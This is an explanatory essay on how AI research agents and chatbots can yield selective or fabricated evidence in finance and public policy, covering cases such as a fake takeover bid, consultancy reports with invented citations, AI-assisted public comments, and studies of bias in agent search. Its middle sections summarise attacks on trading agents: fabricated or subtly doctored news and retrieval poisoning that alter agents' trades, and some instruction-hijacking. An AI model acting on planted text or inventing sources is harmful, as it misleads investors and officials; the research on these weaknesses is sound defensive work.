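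The same article mentions a case in which the intent was clear. Two analysts at another Chinese broker took 180,000 and 50,000 yuan (roughly $25,000 and $7,000) to write research that would draw attention to an electronics company's shares. A court fined both and sentenced them to prison. The article mentions no use of AI, but the case gives an idea of what a favourable report used to cost and the risk involved. The buyer had to find a corruptible analyst, pay, and hope that nobody talked. Someone using a deep research agent has no accomplice to pay or who could testify, although the report also lacks a respected broker's name.

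The third case involves fabrication. Christopher Woolcott, a small investor from London, invented a £154 million takeover bid for Touchstone Exploration, an oil and gas company listed in London and Toronto. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes the scheme in *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*. Woolcott held shares in Touchstone and stood to gain if the company announced the bid. He used several false identities and forged documents to make it look credible. A court gave him a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years, according to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (10 November 2026).

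AI had a supporting role in the scheme. The FCA's statement on the guilty plea doesn't mention it, but Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports that the prosecutor told the court Woolcott had admitted using ChatGPT for document templates and guidance. This is very different from using a deep research agent to search public documents and select among them. The scheme also failed early. Touchstone's chief executive thought that a cash offer at almost double the share price was "too good to be true", the company never announced the offer, and investigators later connected the supposed bidders' phone numbers to a single handset. Woolcott had bought almost £70,000 of shares and might have made a profit of about the same amount.

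A forger leaves forged documents behind, and a bank can confirm that it never wrote a letter attributed to it. The Norvik paragraph about service income and renewed contracts contains no forgery to expose. If Woolcott had instead published ten true facts about Touchstone and left out five others, the chief executive would have had no reason to be suspicious, and a prosecutor probably wouldn't have had a case.

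### When software reads the report

Programs are increasingly the first to read financial texts. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) cites surveys which found that 19% of retail investors across 13 countries, and 30% in the United States, use AI tools to choose or change their investments. Some brokers, including Robinhood, now let customers connect AI agents that place trades for them. An agent can then accept a claim and trade on it within seconds of publication, without a person checking whether the offer is too good to be true.

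In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how easily false text misleads such agents, using about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 American shares. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, averaged over five kinds of misleading text, one of which was selective evidence. Direct attempts to give the agent new instructions, which security researchers have studied much more, worked only 14% of the time. The difference makes sense because the agent's job is to act on news, and a false story looks like ordinary news.

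The figure for changed decisions includes cases where the agent still bought but changed the number of shares. The main agent also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. Larger models only partly solved the problem, as invented facts still misled GPT-4o 93% of the time and GPT-5 did no better. Organizing several agents in a hierarchy lowered the rate to 9%, while having them debate as equals left it at 74%. GPT-5, the study's frontier model, dates from August 2025, so the results may not hold for the GPT-6 models.

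*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) altered real news about Bitcoin in small ways instead of inventing events. These subtler distortions had less effect, shifting 26.67% of the agent's decisions. The setting also helped the attacker, because on average 69% of what the agent retrieved was doctored, and the attack could alter the agent's own instructions, which someone who only publishes a report cannot do. Giving the agent a structured history of prices made it steadier. A selective report on Norvik would probably have a smaller effect on an agent that also reads the company's filings and the financial press, unless the promoter had also filled the search results.

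Both studies measured the decisions of simulated traders, so they provide no direct evidence about prices. One misled agent with $20,000 won't move the market, but if thousands of agents run on the same few models and read the same feeds, a text that misleads one may mislead many at once.

Summaries can mislead software even when no one has planted anything in them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using 300 quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls from the largest American companies. They had a language model judge each document as bearish, neutral or bullish (in effect, sell, hold or buy), then judge again from only a summary about 4% as long, written by GPT-5.4 mini. When GPT-5.4 mini was simply asked for the most important facts, the decision changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls.

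Part of this is noise, since a language model may give a different answer when it reads the same document twice. Klement (2026), in *Flippin’ heck*, an investment newsletter, puts this rerun baseline at about 11% for filings and 9% for calls. The paper itself gives 7.0% and 5.7%. The two accounts mostly agree, because Klement's figures are for one of the two judging models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while the paper averages it with Claude Haiku 4.5. The spread that Lee and colleagues report implies that Claude's answer changed on only about 3% of the filings. For Gemini alone, a rough estimate of what the summary added is

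| | Decisions changed after a summary | Decisions changed on a rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 33.0% | about 11% | about 22 points |
| Earnings calls | 23.9% | about 9% | about 15 points |

The summaries were mostly accurate in what they included, but they lost context, such as the caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts a reader needs to judge how much weight to give a headline number. Such facts made up 25% of the filings but only 9% of the summaries. When the researchers restored the missing context to summaries that had changed a decision, the original decision returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts. Asking the summariser to keep the context reduced the rate of changed decisions substantially for filings, to 21.2%, but only slightly for calls.

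The result is selective evidence without a promoter, as if a summary had kept Norvik's growth in service income and dropped the tender.

A changed decision isn't necessarily a worse one, and the study compared language models only with each other, not with human analysts or with how the shares later performed. Another test suggests that the lost context did matter. In a commercial forecasting product, more careful summaries improved the match between predicted and actual returns by 8.3% over the full documents and by 23.8% over plain summaries. These figures imply that the match was about an eighth weaker with plain summaries than with the full documents. The main test mostly used small, cheap models as summarisers and judges. Its results may not carry over to the largest models now on sale, but a firm would use cheap models to read thousands of filings.

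### Models as fraud warnings

Language models can also protect investors. Powdthavee posed as a client and asked seven models and 1,201 people for advice on investments that ranged from ordinary index funds to outright frauds. In 3,360 conversations, the models never endorsed a fraudulent investment in their first answer. The people, who mostly rated themselves as financially literate but were not professional advisers, endorsed 13% to 14% of the fraudulent investments.

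The models gave very slightly stronger warnings when the client was already enthusiastic, although Powdthavee had expected them to go easy on such a client, as language models often do elsewhere. When the client kept pushing, the models switched to endorsing the investment in only 9 of 3,350 answers. GPT-4o mini was the weakest of the seven under pressure and often dropped most of its warning, while Claude and Gemini became a little firmer.

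These are good results, and they count against the idea that AI will simply make investors more gullible. But they apply better to obvious frauds than to subtle ones. Many of the test cases were recognizable from impossible returns or the structure of the scheme, and the models gave weaker warnings about investments that were merely implausible. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave little warning about risky but legitimate products. Some of the models' success may also reflect general caution, since they endorsed the safe investments only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the people. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, and the experiment did not test current ones.

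A model that recognises a promise of 40% a year without risk might well have warned Touchstone's investors about Woolcott's bid. It's much less likely to flag the Norvik report, where every claim is believable and the main fault is an omission.

### Ranking cases by likely harm

Someone with fifty suspicious reports and time to investigate five can rank them by what would happen if people believed each one, which is a better guide than the quality of the writing. The effect depends on how liquid the asset is, who reads the report, whether the damage can be reversed, and what position the publisher holds in the asset.

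Liquidity is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. An order for €100,000 is a tenth of a day's business in a share that trades €1 million a day, and a ten-thousandth in one that trades €1 billion. A report can therefore push the price of a small company much further. Small companies have so far had some protection because they offer little profit. In Institutional Investor's *The Dark Money Secretly Bankrolling Activist Short Sellers*, Block explains that a short seller who can place only $5 million to $25 million on a trade can't support a fund that way. Agents weaken this protection by lowering the cost of each report. If a week of an analyst's work costs €3,000, a scheme with an expected profit of €2,000 isn't worth trying, but at €10 a report it is, and so are a hundred others like it. (These sums are assumptions.)

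The harm from a misleading report depends less on the size of its audience than on how much money the audience controls and whether it checks the report's claims. Misleading three pension trustees with €20 million to invest may do more harm than misleading 100,000 newsletter readers, some of whom will dispute the report publicly. Trading agents that all read the same feed are also among the most dangerous audiences, because there are many of them and they may all react the same way.

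Reversibility is how far the harm can be undone once the truth comes out. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in three minutes. It recovered almost as quickly, so most shareholders lost nothing, but those who had sold at the bottom lost money. A fund that buys a stake in an unlisted company because of a bad report may be unable to sell it for years.

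Assessing the publisher's position means asking who gains if readers believe the report, how much, and whether readers were told. An undisclosed stake should make a report a much higher priority, even if every sentence in it is true.

Applied to the cases above, and to a Norvik report sent to trustees who are considering a private stake, the four criteria give this order:

| Case | Liquidity | Audience | Reversibility | Publisher's position |
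|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik report for trustees (invented) | Almost none | Three people who control a large sum | Poor, since the fund can't easily sell | Hidden |
| Woolcott's bid, had Touchstone announced it | Low | Investors in a small company | Poor for anyone who bought near the bid price | Almost £70,000 of shares, hidden |
| Citrini scenario | Very high | Over 119,000 subscribers, and trading desks | Fairly good, with a public rebuttal within days | Bets against AI's likely losers, described on television |
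| Founder Securities report | Varies across the property sector | A broker's clients | Good, since a government website settles the date | None reported |

The order is a matter of judgment, and someone who cares most about the stability of whole markets would put the Citrini essay first. Judged by losses to particular investors, the less publicized cases at the top deserve more attention than they usually get. The Citrini essay was in the headlines for a week, but nobody outside the boardroom would hear about the trustees.

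The most worrying case in the table is the invented one. As of December 2026, there is no proven case of someone using a deep research agent to produce selective research that misled investors. Citrini published a scenario and labelled it as one, the cause of Founder's error is unknown, and Woolcott forged documents with some help from a chatbot. The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because such misuse is hard to prove. A one-sided report is weak evidence of bad faith, and the publisher usually holds the better evidence, such as discarded drafts.

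## Judging the harm in public policy

Suppose a ministry is considering a minimum efficiency standard for industrial pumps. Norvik's newest model would meet it and most rival pumps would not, so the rule would bring Norvik customers, while factories and farms would pay more for their pumps. A misleading report about the rule could do harm by convincing a few officials, even if it never moved a share price or reached thousands of readers. The damage would also be harder to see than a loss on shares, because a bad rule has no market price that falls back to €10 two weeks later.

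### Where reports enter a decision

Reports can reach the ministry by several routes. It may pay a consultancy for advice before drafting the rule. Think tanks, which are research organisations that try to influence policy, publish papers on energy saving. The ministry's own staff write an impact assessment, which adds up the rule's expected costs and benefits. Norvik sends members of parliament a lobbying brief. Near the end, the ministry holds a public consultation, in which anyone may comment on the draft.

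A weak figure can pass from one of these documents to the next. Suppose that the country has 200,000 industrial pumps, that each uses €1,000 of electricity a year, and that the rule would cost buyers €25 million a year. If the impact assessment accepts the unsupported claim that the new pumps use a fifth less electricity, the yearly saving is

$$200{,}000 \times €1{,}000 \times 0.20 = €40 \text{ million}$$

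and the rule appears to leave the country €15 million a year better off. If the true saving is a twentieth, it comes to €10 million, and the rule leaves the country €15 million a year worse off.

Such figures are hard to remove later. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) warn about computer simulations of how a population would respond to a policy. Even a result everyone knows to be provisional, they argue, can gain authority once it enters the official record, and later work may treat it as a baseline. The same could probably happen to a number from a consultant's report.

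### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. CFO Dive puts the contract's original value at about A$440,000. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told journalists the report was "full of fabricated references", according to Fortune (2025).

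*Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report* notes that only 127 of the 141 sources in the original reference list appear in the corrected version of 3 October. The corrected version also drops an invented quotation attributed to a federal judge's ruling. The 14 missing sources only roughly indicate how many were faulty, since Deloitte may have corrected others without deleting them. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), a further corrected version replaced the October version on 3 February 2026.

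Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or 22% of the report's price. The exact sum comes from the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a party press release about a Senate hearing. Accounting Times quotes the department as saying that the substance of the review stands and the recommendations have not changed. If so, the faulty references can't have contributed much to the recommendations.

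There is no sign of a deep research agent in this case. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten a summary of a court case and complete the citations. For the citations, the team pasted in the source list and draft footnotes and asked the software to finish them according to a style guide. A separate ChatGPT-based tool analysed computer code. The errors therefore arose in clerical work at the end of the project, with models that are now old. According to the letter, staff reviewed the output and caught some of the errors. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology, Deloitte took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

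A Canadian province had a similar experience with a Deloitte report on its shortage of nurses and doctors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes several fake studies attributed to real researchers.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published a report on chronic disease in children, usually called the MAHA report. Cabinet members and government scientists wrote it. *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a Washington Post article carried by the Daily Herald, counted 522 footnotes in an early version, at least 37 of which appeared more than once, and at least 21 dead links. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* identified seven sources that do not seem to exist.

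Some web addresses in the footnotes contained "oaicite", a marker left by OpenAI's software. This is good evidence that someone used an OpenAI tool to gather at least some of the references. The marker doesn't show which tool, and nobody has established that it was a deep research agent.

The White House called the problems "formatting issues" and replaced all seven sources. Within about two days of its first story, NOTUS found that officials had changed at least 18 citations and that several of the replacements were real papers but still didn't support the text. The original report cited a nonexistent paper by Harold Farber, a lung specialist, for the claim that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases. The corrected report made a vaguer claim and cited a real study by Farber. But that study covered one public insurance programme in Texas between 2011 and 2015, and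 Farber had already told reporters that applying it to the whole country would be a "tremendous leap of faith".

Something similar happened to a claim that talking therapy works better than medication for children. The first version cited a real review that had not examined talking therapy at all. The second cited an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who said it covered only adults. The corrections had replaced some invented references with real ones but gave readers no better reason to believe the claims.

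### KPMG's report on agentic AI

KPMG published *Total Experience* in October 2025 to promote agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks with little supervision. The report was marketing, so there was no client to refund, and it was aimed more at businesses than governments. It is still relevant to public policy because it made claims about public bodies, including Britain's National Health Service and Transport for London, and because a policy paper might cite a report from a large consultancy.

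GPTZero, which sells AI detection and citation-checking tools, examined all 45 references in KPMG's report. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 had a wrong title or other altered details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero profits from such discoveries, but it published its verdict on each reference, and The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says the Financial Times verified the errors. KPMG then withdrew the report. Sherman's *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (2026) quotes KPMG as saying it was reviewing how the report came to be published.

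GPTZero also judged whether each source it could trace supported the claim attached to it. Combining its two lists gives this table:

| Reference | Supports the claim | Partly | Does not | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Untraceable (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate references in KPMG's report fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 altered ones. Five is a very small sample, and one of the two failures looks like a misplaced footnote. Still, in this report, a correct reference did not show whether the claim was sound. In a typical failure, KPMG said that JR East, a Japanese railway, had AI agents that recommend journeys and predict disruption, but cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

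GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool to find companies using agentic AI, and that the tool stretched what it found to fit the request. If so, this is the closest of the three cases to misuse of a deep research agent. Asking for examples of success encourages selective evidence. But GPTZero inferred this from the pattern of errors, and KPMG did not name a tool in its statement. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had meanwhile repeated the report's claims, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 cited the report.

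### Letters from people who did not write them

Consultations have a different weakness, because the number of people who seem to hold an opinion may influence officials. In June 2025 Southern California's air regulator voted 7 to 5 against two rules that would have put fees on gas heaters and favoured electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered campaign platform. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* carries the Los Angeles Times report on its investigation.

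The headline goes further than the evidence. The article says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI, and Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using it in this case. The regulator's staff wrote to 172 of the people named on the letters. Five replied: two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of letters sent without the person's knowledge could be from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, since someone surprised by the enquiry may be more likely to answer it, or may take it for a scam and ignore it.

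The letters were also not the only pressure on the board. A federal prosecutor had threatened legal action, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. But the stakes were high enough for even a small influence to matter. The regulator estimated that the rules would save $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053. If the letters made rejection just five percentage points more likely, the expected loss is

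$$0.05 \times \$25 \text{ billion} = \$1.25 \text{ billion}$$

before subtracting what households would have spent on new heaters. The five points are an assumption, and the board could still revive the rules, which it sent back to a committee. The sum does show why a consultant's fee or a refund is a poor measure of the harm in policy.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments submitted in their names. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) traced oil company money to a group opposing the region's water heater rules, which regulators have recommended delaying. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports calls for a crackdown on apparently fake comments against renewable energy. It is often unclear whether AI wrote the comments. None of these campaigns needed a deep research agent, because short letters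 sent under other people's names require no research.

Officials have mostly responded by changing how people can write to them. The Southern Californian regulator is considering a secure portal for comments and stronger verification. In Ireland, an office that hears appeals over requests for environmental information no longer accepts them by email, only through a web form or by post. In the internal discussion quoted in TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), staff liked the form's word limit and hoped it would help them find the argument in long AI-written appeals. One pointed out that people could paste AI text into the form, and another worried about accessibility. The office told the website that it had no evidence of automated appeals, which the €50 fee per appeal would make expensive.

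Portals, fees and word limits can reduce the volume of comments, and identity checks can expose comments filed under someone else's name. None of these measures stops a real company from submitting one carefully slanted report under its own name.

### Why the known cases may be the wrong sample

An invented reference is easy to expose once someone looks it up. Farber told reporters by email that the asthma paper wasn't real, and a journal's table of contents was enough to settle other cases. These checks would not catch a one-sided report that cites only real studies. The public record therefore probably overstates how common invented references are, relative to one-sided selection, in the reports officials receive.

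The way these cases came to light supports this. GPTZero finds its subjects with an automated search for faulty citations, which would miss a slanted report whose citations were all accurate. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five occasions when AI hallucinations embarrassed governments, and such stories usually begin with something that doesn't exist. The nonexistent papers in the MAHA report also gave reporters a reason to ask scientists about the real ones. If all 522 footnotes had led to genuine articles, fewer people might have asked scientists about them.

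The cost of checking points the same way. At two minutes each, a person can confirm that 522 sources exist in about 17 hours. Reading each source for 20 minutes to see whether it supports the claim takes 174 hours. Searching for the studies that the authors left out has no natural end, and it requires someone who knows the field. (The timings are assumptions.)

It is tempting to conclude that slanted reports must be common because nobody has caught them, but that doesn't follow. Suppose that officials received $n$ deliberately slanted agent-written reports last year, and that each had a probability $p$ of public exposure, independently of the others. The chance that none came to light is

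$$P(\text{no known case}) = (1-p)^n$$

If there were 100 such reports and each had a 1% chance of being exposed, the chance that none would be exposed is 37%, so a lack of known cases would be unsurprising. If each had a 5% chance, that figure falls to 0.6%, and a lack of known cases would be strong evidence that there weren't 100 of them. If there were no such reports, there would certainly be no known cases. A lack of known cases therefore always counts somewhat against the idea that the problem is large, but how much depends on $p$, the chance of exposing each report, which nobody has measured. Experts could estimate $p$ by examining a random sample of submissions, including those that no one has complained about.

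People do sometimes find errors that have nothing to do with references. Andrew Little, the mayor of Wellington in New Zealand, said that a Deloitte report on the city's staffing had counted some employees twice and overstated expenses by $21.5 million. Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, reports that the fine print warned against using the report for decisions. The mayor claimed that AI wrote large parts of it, but there is no evidence that a deep research agent was used. The council could also spot these errors unusually easily because it has its own records of whom it employs, while a ministry reading a report on pump efficiency usually has no comparable records to check it against.

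### When the other side answers

Many people who work in policy would find this familiar. Companies, unions and charities have always sent officials research that supports their case, and nobody expects a lobbying brief to be balanced. The remedy is to hear from opponents, who have good reason to look for what the brief left out. On this view, slanted reports do little damage as long as both sides can produce them, and agents may even help by making it easier to reply.

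A recent American court case shows the remedy working. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the conditions for its teenage pregnancy prevention grants to favour teaching abstinence alone. Several counties, a sex education charity and a branch of Planned Parenthood sued. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that HHS had cited seven articles, of which two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals it named. The judge, Christopher Cooper, called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is a suspicion rather than a finding about any particular tool. The plaintiffs also supplied the missing evidence, which no citation check could have done. Public Citizen quotes the court as saying that "unrebutted" evidence showed abstinence-only programmes to be generally ineffective.

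On 19 August 2026, the *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from carrying out the policy while the case continues. But the court declined to restore funding that HHS had already cut, according to NOTUS's *Judge Blocks Trump’s Abstinence-Only Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*. The remedy also required opponents with lawyers, a direct interest in the money and several months to pursue the case.

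A short deadline leaves little time to check reports. Suppose that the consultation on pumps lasts a month, and that a farmers' association which opposes the rule has one analyst with 40 hours free. Checking 16 reports from Norvik and its allies at two and a half hours each would fill all 40 hours, unless the reports shared many claims, leaving no time to find omitted evidence or write a reply. In Southern California, the environmental groups that supported the heater rules were well organised and attended the meeting, but the newspaper did not publish its investigation of the letters until the year after the vote.

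Replies are harder to judge when the subject is technical. Luo and colleagues point out that legislators, agency heads and members of the public often lack the knowledge to question a simulation, which then replaces their own judgment. The same is true of much statistical work, and even honest analysts can reach opposing results from the same immigration data. Two contradictory expert reports may leave an official no better informed, and any resulting delay usually benefits whoever prefers the current rules.

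Resources may matter most, because sometimes no rival appears. In the pump example, Norvik could gain millions of euros a year from the rule. If the true saving is a twentieth, the rule costs the average buyer €75 a year for each pump. A farm with two pumps loses €150 a year, which isn't worth a week of reading. An agent could cut that week to an afternoon, but the farmer would first have to know about the consultation.

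## Checking whether the sources were selected to favour one side

Every citation in a one-sided report on Norvik Pumps can be correct, and the report won't link to documents the agent never read. To find those documents, a pension trustee needs to know how an agent reads some documents and misses others, and needs a wider set of documents for comparison.

### How a search becomes one-sided

The slant can start with the user's question, because people tend to choose search terms that match what they already believe. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked participants for their views on six topics, including nuclear energy and bitcoin, and for the term they would type into a search engine. On every topic the terms leaned the same way as the views, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Bad faith doesn't explain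 this, since only 8% of participants in a similar study on food and drink said they had chosen their term to confirm a belief. The wording also changed what people concluded. When the researchers assigned the search terms, participants who looked up the health benefits of caffeine rated its effects at 5.06 out of 7, and those who looked up its risks rated them at 3.51.

A deep research agent writes most of its own queries, but what it finds first influences what it searches for next. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced failed searches back to the earliest mistake from which the agent did not recover. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find, about 78% of failures began while the agent was still looking for a direction. Often it had several plausible leads, followed one before comparing them, and then kept searching along the same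 line. On another benchmark, GAIA, the figure was about 6%. The risk seems to depend on how many plausible starting points a question has, and "Is Norvik a good investment?" has many. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) also looks for confirmation bias at this early stage, in the evidence that language models choose to test rather than in how they interpret it.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* showed that the order of search results also affects agents' answers. The effect was largest for MiniMax M2.5, which gave the wrong answer 66 percentage points more often when the document supporting that answer came first.

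The agent also has to choose which results to open. In the same test, when the document supporting the wrong answer came first, Claude Opus 5 didn't open the document supporting the right answer in 142 of 200 trials. It gave the wrong answer in 43% of those 142 trials, and in none of the 58 trials where it opened that document.

An agent that reads fairly can still stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, in which search agents trained by trial and error answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Even balanced evidence is not a safe reason to stop. *GraphEcho* (2026) describes an agent that has found one independent source for a claim and one against it. The evidence is mixed if those are the only two sources, but five to one in favour if four more supporting sources remain unread. The agent cannot tell which is true from what it has read so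 far.

Small biases at each step multiply. *Illustration, with assumed numbers.* Norvik's press release about its new factory and a customer's tender notice are both online. The agent's queries bring up the release with probability 0.9 and the notice with probability 0.6. It opens them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and the chance that it hasn't stopped by then is 0.95 for the release and 0.7 for the notice. The chances that the agent reads them are

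$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.68 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.21$$

No single step looks scandalous, but the agent is more than three times as likely to read the release as the notice.

### Measuring the slant against an evidence pool

*Search Shapes Conclusions*, published in September 2026, treats the documents an agent reads as a sample, much like the people who answer an opinion poll. A sample needs a population, so the method starts from an evidence pool, which is the set of documents, fixed in advance, against which an auditor judges the agent's selection. Each document $i$ gets a score $Y_i$ from −1, if it clearly opposes the claim, to +1, if it clearly supports it. For a pool of $N$ documents the average is

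$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

The simplest estimate of $\theta^*$ is the average score of the documents the agent read. If the agent is more likely to pick some documents than others, that estimate can be badly wrong.

Suppose the pool for a claim about Norvik has ten documents, five scored +1 and five −1, so the pool average is 0. The agent picks each supporting document with probability 0.16 and each opposing one with probability 0.04. A single pick then has an average score of

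$$5(0.16)(+1) + 5(0.04)(-1) = 0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$$

The evidence is evenly split, but the agent's reading makes it look strongly favourable. To correct this, the auditor divides each score by ten times the probability of picking that document. A supporting document now counts as $1/1.6 = 0.625$. An opposing one counts as $-1/0.4 = -2.5$, four times as much, because the agent was four times less likely to find it. The average becomes

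$$0.8(0.625) + 0.2(-2.5) = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$$

This works for any probabilities above zero. A document that the agent picks with probability $p$ contributes $p \times Y/(10p)$, and $p$ cancels out.

However, the correction is right only on average. A single pick gives an estimate of either 0.625 or −2.5, and no pool could have an average of −2.5. After four independent picks, the correction reduces the typical (root mean square) error only from about 0.72 to 0.63. After 100 picks, it reduces the error from 0.61 to 0.13. Agents often read too few documents for the simple version of the correction to help much.

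The paper therefore adds a prediction. Before the search, a statistical model guesses every document's score from information already available, and the correction applies only to the errors in those guesses. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar m + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average predicted score for the whole pool, $Y_t$ and $m_t$ are the actual and predicted scores of the document picked in round $t$, and $p_t$ is the logged probability of picking it. The agent carries out $T$ rounds out of a possible $K$. Dividing by $s_t$, the probability that the search gets as far as round $t$, makes up for evidence lost through early stopping. The factor $\lambda$, about 0.55 for the medical questions in the study, keeps only part of the correction so that one unlikely pick can't swing the result. (The paper also cuts off any result outside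 the range from −1 to 1.) With one round, all predictions at zero and $\lambda$ at 1, the formula reduces to the Norvik sum.

### Documents the agent cannot reach

Dividing by a probability fails when the probability is zero. Suppose that two of the five opposing documents are behind a paywall. The other eight, five supporting and three opposing, average $2/8 = +0.25$. Nothing in the agent's search shows what the missing fifth of the pool contains, so the best an auditor can do is to assume the two extremes:

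$$0.8(0.25) + 0.2(-1) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8(0.25) + 0.2(+1) = 0.4$$

The pool average lies between 0 and 0.4. The true value, 0, is at the very bottom, because both missing documents are opposed.

These bounds are valid, but they become useless if much of the pool is inaccessible to the agent, because their width is twice the missing share. In one simulation, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The bounds contained the true value in all 16,000 cases, but their average width was 1.93 points on a 2-point scale.

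### Why the correction does not measure the effect of the search

Suppose the search engine now favours Norvik's critics, so the agent picks each opposing document with probability 0.16 and each supporting one with probability 0.04. The average pick moves from +0.6 to −0.6, and a report written from such picks would probably reach the opposite conclusion. The corrected average is 0 in both cases. An auditor who compared only the corrected averages would conclude that the ranking made no difference, even though it moved the average pick by 1.2 points. *Search Shapes Conclusions* proves in general that an estimate that recovers the pool average under every way of searching can't also show how much two ways of searching differ.

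Measuring that difference requires changing the search and running the agent again. The researchers did this for 200 medical questions and two models. In each run, the agent either chose its own documents or was given random ones, and either decided when to stop or had to continue for ten rounds. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 4,800 runs. The effect of letting the agent choose its documents was fairly consistent between repeats, but the effect of letting it decide when to stop was hardly consistent at all. Differences between corrected estimates poorly predicted the measured effect of document choice, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24.

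The check an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. The trustee wants to know what the evidence supports and so needs the corrected average. A company that wants to know whether its agent's ranking or instructions produce slanted reports has to do the reruns.

### How well the correction worked

The table compares the full method with a plain average of the documents read. Error is the average distance between an estimate and the pool average. Sensitivity to order is how far an estimate moves when supporting documents rather than opposing ones rank first.

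| Test | Measure | Documents read | Corrected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical review questions | Error | 0.174 | 0.158 | 9.2% |
| Medical review questions | Sensitivity to order | 0.245 | 0.148 | 39.4% |
| Public agent, debate topics | Error | 0.573 | 0.229 | 60.1% |
| Public agent, debate topics | Sensitivity to order | 0.585 | 0.075 | 87.2% |

The public agent was Open Deep Research, which searched a fixed collection of documents on 36 topics. The figures use only the first two documents it picked in each run. The prediction accounts for much of these large reductions. On the same topics, the prediction alone had an error of 0.240 and no sensitivity to order, since it ignores what the agent reads. The corrected estimate still put the evidence in the wrong category (for, against or neutral) in 31% of runs, down from 49% before correction. In a longer test on debate topics,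 a cruder method that pulled the average of the documents read towards a typical answer had a smaller error than the correction, though it was more sensitive to order.

The study tested small models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, not the larger ones behind commercial products. The method also requires a known pool and logged probabilities, which the reader of a finished report rarely has. The pool itself can be slanted. If Norvik's promoter fills it with the company's press pages, the correction will accurately recover an average that favours the company, so someone without a stake should choose the pool before the search.

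Equal weighting also counts a careful trial the same as a sloppy one, and a copy the same as an original. If four of the five supporting documents in the Norvik pool repeat one press release, counting them as one source leaves two independent supporting sources against five opposing ones, and the average falls from 0 to −3/7, or −0.43. The researchers note that an auditor can set weights for quality and copying in advance, but they did not do this in their tests.

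The method scores whole documents, which may be its most serious limit for a report like the one on Norvik. Norvik's annual report contains both the rise in service income and the fall in orders, so an agent that opened it and used only the rise would pass the audit.

### When the user suggests the wrong answer

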